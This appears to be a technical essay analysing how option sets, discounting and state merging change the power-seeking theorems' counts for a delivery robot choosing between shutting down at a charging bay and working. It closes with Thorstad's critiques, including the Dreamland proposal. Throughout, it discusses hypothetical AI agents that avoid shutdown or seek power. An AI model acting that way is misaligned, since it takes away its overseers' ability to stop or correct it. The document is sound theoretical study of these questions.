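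Because the optimal values are equal, the planner and the ground agent also agree on which first actions are optimal. If an optimal option starts by going right, the planner's whole course of action achieves the ground optimum, so going right is also optimal for the ground agent. Conversely, any optimal primitive action is still available as an option. The added multi-step options may repeat ground visit distributions or produce averages of them, but an average can't be uniquely best. The non-dominated visit distributions are therefore the same, and the original theorems apply unchanged.

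Abel points out that offering options alongside primitive actions can slow learning, because the algorithm has more choices at each step and a larger space of policies to search. He thinks it often makes sense to keep only the options. But he warns that replacing the primitive actions can make near-optimal behaviour impossible to represent, in which case the algorithm cannot learn it.

Comparing planners by their optimal values also assumes that they finish their calculations. Precup and colleagues used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states its options lead to. They tested it in a grid of four rooms, with the goal two steps below a hallway. After six rounds of updates, a planner with both primitive actions and hallway options had found an optimal policy for every state. With primitive actions alone, only states within six steps of the goal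 had non-zero values by then.

The speed-up favours the states that options lead to. In the nine-state example, let one terminal state be the goal, with value 1, and start all other values at 0. After one round with the extended set, the planner at s0 has found a route to the goal if it is X1, X2 or A, because a single option covers both steps. If the goal is B, C or D, every choice at s0 still has an estimated value of 0. Across the six possible goals, the planner prefers left in two cases and right in one. After a second round, it prefers left in two and right in four. A planner that stops early may therefore behave as if it had only the reduced option set, even though the primitive actions are available.

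### Where an option may start

The options' start sets matter, as well as whether there is an option for each outcome. Suppose the robot has all six options, but "go to B", "go to C" and "go to D" can start only at h, because the robot must see those benches from the lab entrance before it can steer towards them. "Go to A" can start at s0 or h, and from s0 it runs through h without stopping.

The planner at s0 can then choose only X1, X2 or A. The robot may pass through the one state where the other three options could start, but it is still carrying out "go to A" there, so the planner makes no decision. Docking wins by 2 to 1 even though the set has more options for benches than for bays.

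Adding a short option, "go to the lab entrance", which stops at h, restores the ground ratio. The robot could already reach h, but now the planner can choose among all four benches there. In a real system, an option that seems to accomplish little may change the count more than one that completes a whole task.

Start sets can also remove shutdown. Sutton and colleagues' docking robot can begin to dock only when its charger is in sight. If the charging bays are visible only from l and no option takes the robot to l, it can't dock from s0. In the restated proposition, F_G and F_G′ must therefore contain only the visit distributions of plans that can run from s, with each option starting where the previous one stopped.

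Some formulations avoid these gaps. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* defines an option as a policy and a stopping rule, without a start set, so every option can begin in every state. The planner still makes decisions only where an option stops. If the bench options can begin anywhere, "go to D" is available at s0 and the problem in this example disappears.

### Interrupting an option

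One can let the agent abandon an option partway instead of adding places to stop. Sutton and colleagues' interruption method uses values the planner has already computed. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of making a fresh choice in its current state. If a fresh choice is worth more, the agent ends the option and picks another. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for discounted reward, the interrupted policy is worth at least as much as the original one from every state. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends interruption to average reward.

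Interruption helps only where another option can begin. With the reduced set of X1, X2 and A, the robot on its way to A could stop at h, but the only option that starts there is "go to A", so the split remains 1 to 2. With all six options and the start sets just described, the robot could switch at h from "go to A" to B, C or D, so one might expect the ground ratio to return.

Whether it does depends on when the planner takes interruption into account. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 at D, 0.5 at X1, 0.2 at A and 0 elsewhere. A planner that evaluates each option as if it will run to its end compares 0.5 for X1 with 0.2 for A, so the robot docks and never reaches h, where it could have switched to D. If A were worth 0.6 instead, the planner would choose A without considering interruption, and the robot would then stop at h and go to D for 0.9.

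For the orbit with nine different rewards, interruption during execution alone therefore leaves the split at 120,960 for the benches and 241,920 for the bays. In many of the cases where the robot was already going to a bench, it ends up at a better one. To recover the 2 to 1 ratio in favour of the benches, the planner must plan again, taking into account that "go to A" can stop at h. Going right is then worth as much as the best of the four benches, and with the rewards above the planner would choose 0.9 over 0.5.

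### Where the option set comes from

The tendency to keep outcomes within reach thus depends on both the environment and the option set. Two robots in the same building, with the same reward function and equally good planners, may turn in opposite directions at s0 because their engineers gave them different options. Predicting what most reward functions favour therefore requires knowing which plans each robot can carry out, as well as the map of the building.

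Engineers sometimes use algorithms to discover options instead of writing them by hand, and some of these methods may favour one side. Abel describes an early method by McGovern and Barto that finds states appearing in every successful run and in no unsuccessful one, then builds options that lead to them. If a run of the delivery robot counts as successful when it ends at a bench, h meets both requirements and l meets neither, so the method would supply an option for reaching h but none for reaching l. If the planner at s0 has only that option, it can't dock under any reward function.

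Turner and colleagues mention a related method that looks for bottlenecks, states through which many routes pass, and they regard these states as useful for a wide range of goals. A robot that acquires its options this way may have more options that lead towards states with many futures than away from them. If its engineers also keep the primitive actions, and its planner finishes calculating, the robot again makes the same choice at s0 as the ground agent. If they discard the primitive actions, the outcome depends partly on how they define a successful run. If the engineers had collected the runs to teach the robot to recharge, the same method would have found l instead of h, and a planner with only that option at s0 would always dock.

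## How the length of options changes discounting and foresight

Two planners with the same options can make different choices if one discounts each step and the other discounts each option as a single decision. "Dock in X1" might take two steps and "go to A" ten, but the second planner would discount them equally. So far the planner has discounted every step. The figures below for the nine-state example and its variants are derivations, not published results.

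### What a planner needs to know about an option

To compare options, a planner must predict what each one earns and where it stops. Precup and colleagues give every option a model with two parts. Suppose option o starts in state s, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops after D steps, where D may be random. With rewards attached to states, the two parts are

reward part: r(s, o) = the expected value of R(s) + γ·R(s₁) + … + γ^(D−1)·R(s_(D−1))

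transition part: p(s′ | s, o) = the expected value of a quantity that is γ^D if o stops in s′ and 0 if it stops anywhere else.

The reward of the stopping state counts towards the next option. The best value the planner can achieve from s is then

V(s) = the maximum over o of r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)·V(s′), summed over all stopping states s′.

For the option "go to A" from s0, the reward part is R(s0) + γ·R(h), and the transition part is γ² at A and 0 elsewhere. Staying at A forever has value R(A)/(1−γ), so going to A and staying there has value R(s0) + γ·R(h) + γ²/(1−γ)·R(A), the same as making the journey with primitive actions.

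The entries of the transition part add up to the expected value of γ^D, which is less than 1, because each entry combines the chance of reaching a state with a discount for the time it takes. At γ = 0.9, the discount multiplies the value of the result by 0.81 for a two-step option, 0.35 for a ten-step option and less than 0.00003 for a hundred-step option. Treating a hundred steps as one decision therefore doesn't give its result more weight in planning.

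*Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem using two goals, one k steps away with reward z and the other K steps away with a larger reward Z. The agent chooses the distant goal only if γ^K·Z > γ^k·z, whether it walks there one action at a time or uses one option for each goal. If the rewards are 1 and 2 and the better goal is eight steps further away, γ must be above about 0.917.

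### Discounting per decision

Harutyunyan and colleagues propose three separate discount rates. One applies to rewards inside an option, a second, γ_p, applies to each step in the transition part, and a third, γ_d, applies once whenever an option stops. The transition part becomes γ_d times the expected value of γ_p^D. Setting γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1 gives pure per-decision discounting, under which a two-step option and a hundred-step option are discounted equally.

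One experiment used a grid with a goal worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 2. As the grid grew, the planner with ordinary discounting performed worse, while the planner with per-decision discounting did equally well at every size. In another task, an agent could go for one large reward or collect a series of smaller rewards with a larger total. When the rewards had no noise, an agent with γ_p above the discount factor used inside options quickly learned to collect the series, even when the factor inside options was very low.

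Engineers may also want per-decision discounting because it makes the transition part easier to learn. If an option's duration varies, so does γ^D, and an estimate from a few runs will be noisy. Harutyunyan and colleagues remove that source of noise by setting γ_p = 1, though the planner's values then generally differ from those under ordinary discounting.

A drawback of per-decision discounting is that a planner can value the same route differently depending on how its engineers divided it into options. Precup and colleagues showed that when one option runs after another, the transition part of the combined option is the product of the two options' transition parts. Splitting a ten-step option into two five-step options therefore leaves the per-step penalty unchanged, since γ⁵ × γ⁵ = γ¹⁰, but changes the per-decision penalty from γ_d to γ_d².

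### Looking one decision ahead

The difference between steps and decisions is greatest for a planner that values only the next state it reaches. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the robot at s0 goes left or right equally often with primitive actions, as Turner and colleagues found for γ = 0.

If the planner has one option for each of the six terminal states and values only the state where an option stops, it compares six rewards, four of them at benches. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the robot goes right in four cases out of six. Whatever the rewards are, the planner chooses the same terminal state as a ground agent that maximizes average reward, even though it looks only one decision ahead and the ground agent plans for an endless future.

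A planner that is short-sighted when time is counted in decisions can therefore still tend to stay on, as a far-sighted one would. In a comment below the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) separates two meanings of "farsighted". In his theorems, the word refers to the discount rate, and the agent is assumed to find the optimal policy at that rate. In everyday use, it can also mean how many steps ahead an agent can plan. Options extend planning in the second sense because one decision can cover a hundred steps.

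The result depends on the planner ignoring the rewards of the states an option passes through. If the planner instead adds up the rewards of all the states an option enters, it compares R(h) plus the reward of the best bench with R(l) plus the reward of the best bay. When all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, it goes right in exactly 60% of cases.

The result also depends on where the options stop. Suppose the planner at s0 can choose "dock in X1", "dock in X2" or "go to the lab entrance", and picks a bench only after reaching the entrance, h. A planner that calculates all the way to the end takes into account the four benches beyond the entrance. One that values only the next stopping state compares a single reward, R(h), with the two at the bays, and heads right to the entrance in one case out of three.

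### When the benches are further away

So far both sides have been the same distance from s0. Suppose the lab is at the end of a longer corridor, so each bench takes 10 steps to reach, while each charging bay still takes 2. The planner has all six options. Every state on the way has zero reward, and the six terminal rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let M₄ be the highest of the four bench rewards and M₂ the higher of the two bay rewards. With discounting per step, the best journey to the right is worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ)·M₄, and the best on the left is worth γ²/(1−γ)·M₂. After dividing both by γ²/(1−γ), we find that going right is optimal when

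M₂ ≤ γ⁸·M₄.

For any number x between 0 and 1, the chance that both bay rewards are at most x is x². Given M₄, the chance that right is optimal is therefore (γ⁸·M₄)², or γ¹⁶·M₄². The chance that all four bench rewards are at most x is x⁴, so M₄ has density 4x³, and the average of M₄² is the integral of 4x⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Hence

chance that a bench is optimal = (2/3)·γ¹⁶.

The exponent is the number of extra steps (eight) times the number of bays (two), because the discounted bench reward must exceed both bay rewards. With n benches, m bays and d extra steps to the benches, the same argument gives n/(n+m)·γ^(md).

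| Discount rate | Bench optimal, discounting per step | Bench optimal, discounting per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 57% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 66% | 67% |

The two sides are equally likely when γ is about 0.982. Below that value, a planner that discounts per step usually docks, even though it has an option for every bench and finds the best plan.

Under per-decision discounting, every terminal state is one decision away, so the planner picks the highest of the six terminal rewards. A bench has the highest reward in two thirds of cases, whatever the lengths of the options. But the journeys still take different amounts of time, so no permutation matches them in the ground MDP at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Per-decision discounting leaves this asymmetry out of the planner's calculation. At γ = 0.9, the two ways of discounting lead to different choices in about 54% of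 cases, and in each of these the per-decision planner chooses a bench while the per-step planner docks.

Reversing the distances has the opposite effect. If the charging bays take 10 steps to reach and the benches take 2, the chance that a bay is optimal is (1/3)·γ³², or about 1% at γ = 0.9. The robot almost always goes to a bench, mostly because the bays are far away.

The average duration isn't enough to calculate these chances. Suppose every bench option takes either 2 or 18 steps with equal probability, which still averages 10. At γ = 0.9, its expected penalty factor is (0.9² + 0.9¹⁸)/2, or about 0.48, compared with 0.35 for an option that always takes 10 steps. The chance that a bench is optimal rises from 12% to 23%, because fast runs raise an option's value more than equally likely slow runs lower it.

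The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the rewards. If the terminal rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, and the steps before them still give zero reward, delay helps because it postpones the penalty. At γ = 0.9, a bench is then optimal in about 84% of cases.

These probabilities apply to particular distributions of terminal rewards and don't determine what happens in every orbit. The building now has 17 states, nine of them on the way to the benches. In the orbit with a single reward of 1, right is the only optimal direction in 13 cases and left in three, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the robot can also collect a reward in the corridor. With a single penalty of −1, left is the only optimal direction in nine cases and right in one. Neither direction is optimal more often in every orbit, because the longer route has more places for both rewards and penalties.

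An example from TurnTrout shows how discounting by the number of decisions can remove the penalty for a detour. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or on to college. If each career is equally likely to be the best, the student goes straight to college two thirds of the time, even though trade school gives more power by keeping all three careers open. TurnTrout explains that powerful states can be too far out of the way.

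Suppose a planner discounts per decision, has a single option for each complete route, and gets rewards only from the careers. Going to the first career through trade school is then worth as much as going there directly. Starting with trade school is therefore optimal whichever career is best, while going straight to college is optimal only two thirds of the time. If the planner has to make a separate decision after trade school, discounting makes the detour worth less than the direct route again.

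### Average reward and the clock

When reward is averaged per unit of time, the time it takes to reach a terminal state no longer matters. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* defines the reward rate in two ways. The first divides the reward collected over t primitive steps by t and lets t grow. The second divides the expected total reward of n successive options by their expected total length and lets n grow.

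The planner's optimality equation includes a charge for time. If r is the reward an option earns and L is its length, then

q(s, o) = the expected value of r − r̄·L + the best q available where o stops,

where r̄ is the best achievable reward rate and q measures how much better one choice is than another. Suppose the robot can repeat a long job that earns 6 in ten steps or a short job that earns 1 in one step, and both leave it where it started. The best rate is 1 per step, from the short job. After the charge for time, the long job is worth 6 − 10 = −4 and the short job 1 − 1 = 0, so the planner chooses the short job.

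In the building with the distant lab, the robot travels for at most 10 steps and then stays in its terminal state forever, so its reward per unit of time is the reward of that state. A planner with all six options therefore has the same recurrent distributions as the ground agent. Theorem 6.13 applies as before, and a bench is best in two thirds of cases.

This requires terminal states to keep giving reward, as they do in the power-seeking theorems. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that if an absorbing goal gives reward only once, every policy has an average reward of zero. Every option then ties, so neither side has the higher count.

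Reward per decision differs from reward per step. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) uses N(t) for the number of decisions made before time t. In the long run, total reward divided by N(t) equals the reward per step multiplied by the average number of steps per decision. A planner that maximizes reward per decision therefore has a reason to choose long options even when they earn less per step.

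For example, suppose the robot's option for staying at a bench lasts one step and its option for staying docked at a bay lasts two. Each decision then earns the reward once at a bench and twice at a bay. A bench is best when M₄ exceeds 2·M₂, which has a chance of (2/3)/4, or one in six. If the durations are swapped, the chance rises to 47 in 48. The building and the rewards are the same in both cases, and if options were compared by reward per unit of time, the chance would be two thirds in both.

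Penalizing decisions can also shift the count. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) subtract a penalty η each time the agent has to choose a new option. The penalty is meant to represent the computation that each choice requires. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)·η, so longer options have a lower average penalty.

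Suppose each choice carries a penalty of η, and a robot at a bench must choose again at every step, while a docked robot runs one option that never stops. Under average reward per unit of time, working earns its reward minus η per step, and docking earns its full reward. With terminal rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a bench is best in about 52% of cases when η = 0.1 and about 39% when η = 0.2. The swap argument fails because swapping the rewards does not move the penalty from working to docking.

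The two definitions of reward per unit of time can also differ. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* shows that they are equivalent under a "unichain" assumption, which requires every policy to lead eventually to a single recurrent set of states, wherever the agent starts. The nine-state example violates this assumption because it has six terminal states. The definitions still agree in that example when each option reliably leads to one terminal state, but they can differ when chance determines which terminal state an option leads to.

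Suppose a faulty option ends at A half the time and at X1 half the time. A has reward 1 and a one-step option for staying, while X1 has reward 0 and a three-step option for staying. The expected average reward per primitive step is one half, as in the ground MDP. But over n choices to stay, dividing the expected total reward, n/2, by the expected total length, 2n, gives one quarter, because the longer options at X1 get extra weight. To preserve the ground analysis here, the planner has to average over steps within each outcome before averaging over the outcomes.

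Recent learning results rely on the same kind of assumption. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* that the expected squared error of two learning methods shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates. For one method, they replace each option with a one-step action that earns the option's average reward per step and takes effect with probability one divided by the option's average length. This accounts for how long options last, but the proof still assumes a unichain process. They also warn that a process can be unichain when viewed option by option but not step by step, or the reverse.

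Sending the robot back to the start after each task satisfies the unichain assumption, but it makes travel time matter again. The experiments in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* use such a task, in which the agent repeatedly crosses four rooms to a goal. The shortest path takes 16 steps and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the highest possible average reward is 1/16 per step. If our robot spends 10 steps at its destination and then returns at once to s0, a trip to a bench takes 20 steps and a trip to a bay takes 12. A bench is then best when M₂ is below 0.6·M₄, which happens in 24% of cases. The bays are no longer terminal in this version, so docking doesn't shut the robot down permanently.

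## How merging states changes the count of reward functions

So far the delivery robot's planner has been able to tell all nine states apart. In this section, its map merges some of them into blocks. To separate the effect of merging from that of missing options, we assume that the planner can choose any terminal block and maximizes average reward, unless stated otherwise. Every merged state in this example is terminal, so it's clear which block each action leads to. With other mergers, this can be unclear. As before, results without a named source are derivations.

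Unlike using options, merging states makes it unclear whether the rewards we permute belong to the nine ground states or to a smaller number of blocks, and the two choices can give different counts.

### Swapping blocks and swapping states

A reward function Q on blocks corresponds to a ground reward function R that gives each state the reward of its block, so R(s) = Q(φ(s)). If we swap the rewards of two blocks, U and V, could a permutation of the ground states produce the same result?

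If the two rewards differ, a permutation of the states can exchange them only when U and V are the same size. In R, every state in U has reward Q(U), and after the exchange every state in V has it instead. The states outside U and V keep their rewards, and a permutation never changes how many states have each reward, so U and V must be the same size. When they are, we can pair each state in U with one in V and swap the rewards within each pair.

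Suppose the block "off" contains X1 and X2 and has reward 1, while "working" contains the four benches and has reward 0. s0, l and h also have reward 0. The ground reward function then has two 1s and seven 0s, so its orbit has 36 members. Exchanging the rewards of "off" and "working" gives a reward function with four 1s and five 0s, which belongs to a different orbit with 126 members.

A ground permutation acts on blocks only if it maps each block onto a whole block. Take the blocks {X1, X2}, {A, B} and {C, D}. Swapping X1 with A and X2 with B exchanges the first two blocks. Swapping X1 with A and X2 with C does not, because it sends the two bays to different blocks. There are 12 ways to swap the two bays with two of the four benches, and any of them works for the proof in the ground MDP, but only four map each block onto a whole block.

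Keeping the ground orbits and counting only the members that are constant within every block does not always avoid the problem. The swap argument still works on a restricted set of reward functions if each function's partner also belongs to the set. This condition holds with the three blocks of two, but not with one off block and one working block. In the second case, only four members of the orbit with two 1s and seven 0s are constant within the blocks. One of them puts both 1s at the bays and favours docking. The other three put them at two of the states s0, l and h, which leaves the planner indifferent, so docking leads by 1 to 0. By the same reasoning, working leads by 1 to 0 in the orbit with two 0s and seven 1s, so neither side wins in every orbit.

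### Counting the mergers

The alternative is to permute rewards among blocks, regardless of size. Each block then counts once, as each state did in the original theorems. The table gives the counts for orbits in which every block has a different reward.

| Terminal blocks | Blocks in total | Members favouring work | Members favouring docking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing merged | 9 | 241,920 | 120,960 | 2 to 1 |
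| {X1, X2}, {A, B}, {C, D} | 6 | 480 | 240 | 2 to 1 |
| {X1, X2}, {A, B, C, D} | 5 | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 |
| {X1}, {X2}, {A, B, C, D} | 6 | 240 | 480 | 1 to 2 |
| {X1, X2}, {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 8 | 32,256 | 8,064 | 4 to 1 |

As with unmerged states, each terminal block is best for equally many reward functions. With n working blocks and m off blocks, the ratio of reward functions for which a working block is best to those for which an off block is best is therefore n to m.

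Merging the states in pairs leaves the ratio unchanged because it halves the number of outcomes on both sides. The two block swaps, off with {A, B} and off with {C, D}, never produce the same partner reward function. By Turner and Tadepalli's multiple-permutation theorem, block rewards that favor working outnumber those that favor off by at least 2 to 1 in every orbit that isn't all ties.

When each side has one block, swapping the two blocks' rewards reverses every strict preference, so the split is exactly even in every orbit and the planner has no tendency either way. If the map keeps the bays separate but merges the benches, the left side contains a copy of the right side plus an extra block, so most reward functions on these blocks favour docking.

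These directions don't depend on average reward. If we also swap l with h, the proof of Proposition 6.9 applies to the blocks at every discount rate, although the exact ratios may change.

The last row has the same 4 to 1 ratio as the earlier planner with only one docking option. This planner can reach both bays, but its reward function must assign them the same reward.

### What a block's reward stands for

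The counts in the table apply when engineers set each block's reward directly. But if the company cares which bench the robot visits, the rewards belong to the ground states, and the planner needs a rule for turning them into block rewards.

Suppose the six terminal rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the planner uses one off block and one working block. If it averages with equal weights, it compares

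O = (R(X1) + R(X2))/2 with W = (R(A) + R(B) + R(C) + R(D))/4.

If we replace every reward r with 1 − r, the new rewards are just as likely as the old ones, but O becomes 1 − O and W becomes 1 − W, so whichever block was ahead is now behind. Exact ties have probability zero, so each block is ahead with probability 1/2, even though one contains twice as many states as the other.

The working block's chance of being chosen returns to 2/3 if the controller can identify and reach the best state in whichever block the planner chooses, and the planner takes this into account. The planner then compares the higher of the two bay rewards with the highest of the four bench rewards. It makes the same choice at s0 as the ground agent under every reward function, because the block with the highest maximum reward contains the best state overall.

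The difference comes from the expected reward of each block. Turner and colleagues calculate POWER using the expected maximum of uniform draws, which is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four. Before it knows the rewards, a planner that scores blocks by their best state therefore expects 2/3 from the off block and 4/5 from the working block. A planner that averages within blocks expects 1/2 from either.

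A cautious planner might instead score each block by its worst state. The lowest of the six rewards is at a bench in two cases out of three, so the planner prefers working now in only one case out of three, even though the building, the map and the distribution of rewards are the same.

The overall split shows only part of how averaging changes decisions. With the same uniform rewards, the averaging planner and the ground agent turn in different directions in 44 of every 180 cases, or about 24%. In 37 of those 44, the planner docks while the ground agent works. For example, if the rewards are 0.7 at X1, 0.5 at X2, 0.9 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.2 at C and D, the averages are 0.6 for off and 0.4 for working. The planner therefore docks, although A has the highest reward.

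For the other mergers, the chance that a working block is best also depends on the rule.

| Terminal blocks | Independent block rewards | Average of ground rewards | Best ground reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X2}, {A, B}, {C, D} | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| {X1, X2}, {A, B, C, D} | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| {X1}, {X2}, {A, B, C, D} | 33% | 27% | 67% |
| {X1, X2}, {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 80% | 87% | 67% |

The 27% comes from comparing W with two separate bays. Given W, the chance that both bays have lower rewards is W². The average of W² is the variance of W plus the square of its mean, 1/48 + 1/4 = 13/48. In the last row, the off block wins only if all four benches have rewards below O. Given O, the chance of this is O⁴, which averages 31/240, or about 13%. Averaging pulls a merged block's reward towards the middle, so it is less likely to beat several unmerged states at once.

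The 50% in the second row depends on the uniform distribution being symmetric, and it doesn't hold in every orbit. In the nine-member orbit with a single reward of 1 and 0s elsewhere, the block containing the 1 has the higher average, so working is better in four cases and docking in two. With a single reward of 0 and 1s elsewhere, the block containing the 0 has the lower average, so docking is better in four cases and working in two. Averaging treats the robot as if it spent a quarter of its time at each bench when working, or half its time at each bay when docking. No permutation turns one of these recurrent distributions into the other, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply.

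Equal block sizes aren't always enough either, because Abel's definition allows unequal weights within a block. If the off block weights its two bays 0.9 and 0.1 while the bench blocks weight each bench 0.5, the vectors don't match even though every block contains two states.

The right rule depends mainly on the controller. The average is accurate if the controller ignores the ground rewards and picks a bench at random, but too low if it looks for the best bench. If engineers estimate a block's reward from the robot's own visits, the estimate may change as the controller learns. It would start near the average of the four benches, while the robot visits them all, and approach the best bench's reward as the robot comes to visit mostly that one. Under uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favour working would then rise from one half towards two thirds, provided the robot keeps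 trying both sides.

### Can a modeller choose the states at will?

The ratio has ranged from 4 to 1 in favour of working to 2 to 1 in favour of docking, although the building has not changed. Some readers of the power-seeking theorems have similarly objected that a modeller could describe one shutdown state as a million states that look alike to us. Most reward functions would then favour shutdown, because it would include a million possible end states.

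It takes much less for the delivery robot. Suppose the state also records which of four directions a docked robot faces, and the robot can choose the direction. The two bays then give eight off states, compared with four bench states, so reward functions that favor docking outnumber those that favor the benches by 2 to 1.

In another version of the objection, the state includes a log of every action. Different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the diagram of the environment becomes a regular tree, with the same number of branches at every point. If the log never ends and every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER is the same everywhere in the tree. The theorems then don't imply any tendency to seek power, even though the log doesn't affect what the robot can physically do.

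The effect appears in a finite model where the log has ten entries. Suppose the robot has four actions in every state, and at s0 two lead left and two lead right. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible complete logs, with 524,288 on each side. Under average reward, the two sides are now even.

This works only if the log keeps recording the agent's commands after the robot has switched off. If recording stops at shutdown, the left side has eight final logs, from two actions at s0 followed by four at l, while the right side still has 524,288. The count then favours working by 65,536 to 1. An ordinary record of the robot's behaviour, such as security camera footage, is closer to this second case, because a robot that is off does nothing new to record.

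The log also enlarges the set of goals. A reward for being at bench A doesn't depend on the log, and if we count only goals like this, the ratio is 2 to 1 again. The even split comes from adding goals that depend on the commands themselves, such as a reward for any log that begins with "left, right, right". A delivery company would have little reason to write such a goal.

Defenders of the theorems reply that a modeller isn't free to choose the states. A robot's software receives observations and issues commands in particular formats. Once we know those formats and how the building responds to each command, the model follows, provided the observations contain everything needed to predict what happens next. Whether the off state counts as one state or a million is then a factual question, which depends on whether the software receives different inputs in those states and whether its reward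 function could treat them differently. If both are true for the four docking directions, then most of the available reward functions do favour docking.

Critics reply that this moves the subjective choice to an earlier stage, because someone still has to choose the encoding. A programmer could reduce a position in Pac-Man to three states: the start, being caught and surviving. Each move would then lead to one outcome, and avoiding the ghost would no longer be favoured.

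A player with that encoding would play badly, so practical needs do limit the choice. Engineers want an encoding simple enough to use and detailed enough to perform well. The encodings that do both may be similar, but similar encodings can still give different counts. The mergers in the first table use five to eight blocks, and any of them could serve a robot whose only task is to stay at some bench during the day and in some bay at night.

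The two sides are partly answering different questions. The defenders are right about a robot that already exists, since anyone with access to its software can find out which states it distinguishes. But as the critics point out, this doesn't show what robots will do in general. Predicting the behaviour of systems nobody has built yet requires some view about which encodings their engineers will choose.

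### Blocks that a system learns

Some systems learn their blocks instead of using a map that engineers drew. For example, a neural network might assign each camera image to one of a fixed number of codes, and all the images that share a code form a block. Nobody directly decides how many codes the bays or the benches get.

The splitting that the objection describes could then happen by accident. If the dock room has a window and the lab does not, the network might use different codes for a docked robot in the morning, afternoon and evening. These codes would not give the planner three separate outcomes if the robot passed through all of them each day. We would therefore have to count the long-run patterns of codes that the planner can bring about, rather than the codes alone. But if the robot could choose to dock facing the window or the wall, and the codes distinguished the two, it would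 have an extra outcome to choose from.

The defenders' reply has a practical use. After training, engineers can place the robot in each state, record the codes and work out which patterns the planner can reach, all without running an optimal planner. The result holds only for that version of the network, so they have to repeat the check if further training changes the blocks.

The critics' point matters more before training, because two training runs may produce different blocks if they start from different random settings or learn from different images. Suppose an engineer thinks that the first three mergers in the second table are equally likely, and that block rewards will be independent and identically distributed. The robot then has a (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 chance of going to a bench. Uncertainty about the map has removed the tendency to stay on, which was 2 to 1 in the ground MDP.

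The training task could predictably affect which states are merged. A network trained on deliveries needs to distinguish the benches but may not need to distinguish the bays, which would lead to the 4 to 1 merger. One trained to manage battery charging might keep the bays separate and merge the benches, which would give 1 to 2.

The reward function may also shape the blocks, but all the counts above assume that the map stays fixed while the rewards change. If the network would learn a different map under a new reward function, we have to compare each reward function under its own map, and the pairing of reward functions may fail.

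### From counts to predictions about agents

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a way to exploit the splitting of states. The paper replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

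Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, then engineers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original argument about a single shutdown state is no longer convincing either. He has considerable sympathy for the second response.

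In the nine-state example, the engineers could build a small Dreamland by adding five charging bays, for a total of seven bays (the off states) and four benches. When the rewards are all different, docking is optimal for more reward functions than working, by 7 to 4. If the planner merges the seven bays into one block and keeps the benches separate, working is optimal for more, by 4 to 1. So the remedy works only if the planner's reward function can assign different rewards to different bays.

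This suggests that a defender can partly answer the dilemma by counting blocks instead of raw states, on the grounds that agents will tend to treat different ways of being off as equivalent but care about different ways of being active. That may well be true of many agents, but it is a claim about how agents classify outcomes, and the theorems provide no evidence for it.

Thorstad also questions what permuted reward functions have to do with behaviour, since an agent acts on the values it actually has. He thinks the most natural reading of the theorems is that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the many permuted value functions that favour avoiding shutdown. He replies with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these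 outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of those values favour a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of such permutations, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

Merging also changes the fraction in this example. Helping has the highest value in 6 of the 24 permutations, or one in four. If we merge the three crimes into one block called "harm", helping has the highest value in one of the two permutations. Nothing about the person has changed, so neither fraction can be the probability that someone with a different upbringing would have helped.

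Whether an AI system could easily have had rearranged values depends on how it learns its values, which Turner and colleagues do not model. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that current systems understand such things, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. The refusal shows that the model can identify the right answer in a conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent would act during a long task when nobody is asking it such questions.

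Thorstad's broader complaint is that the theorems support too weak a claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power-seeking has been central to recent worries about catastrophic risk from AI. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for existential risk depends on the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

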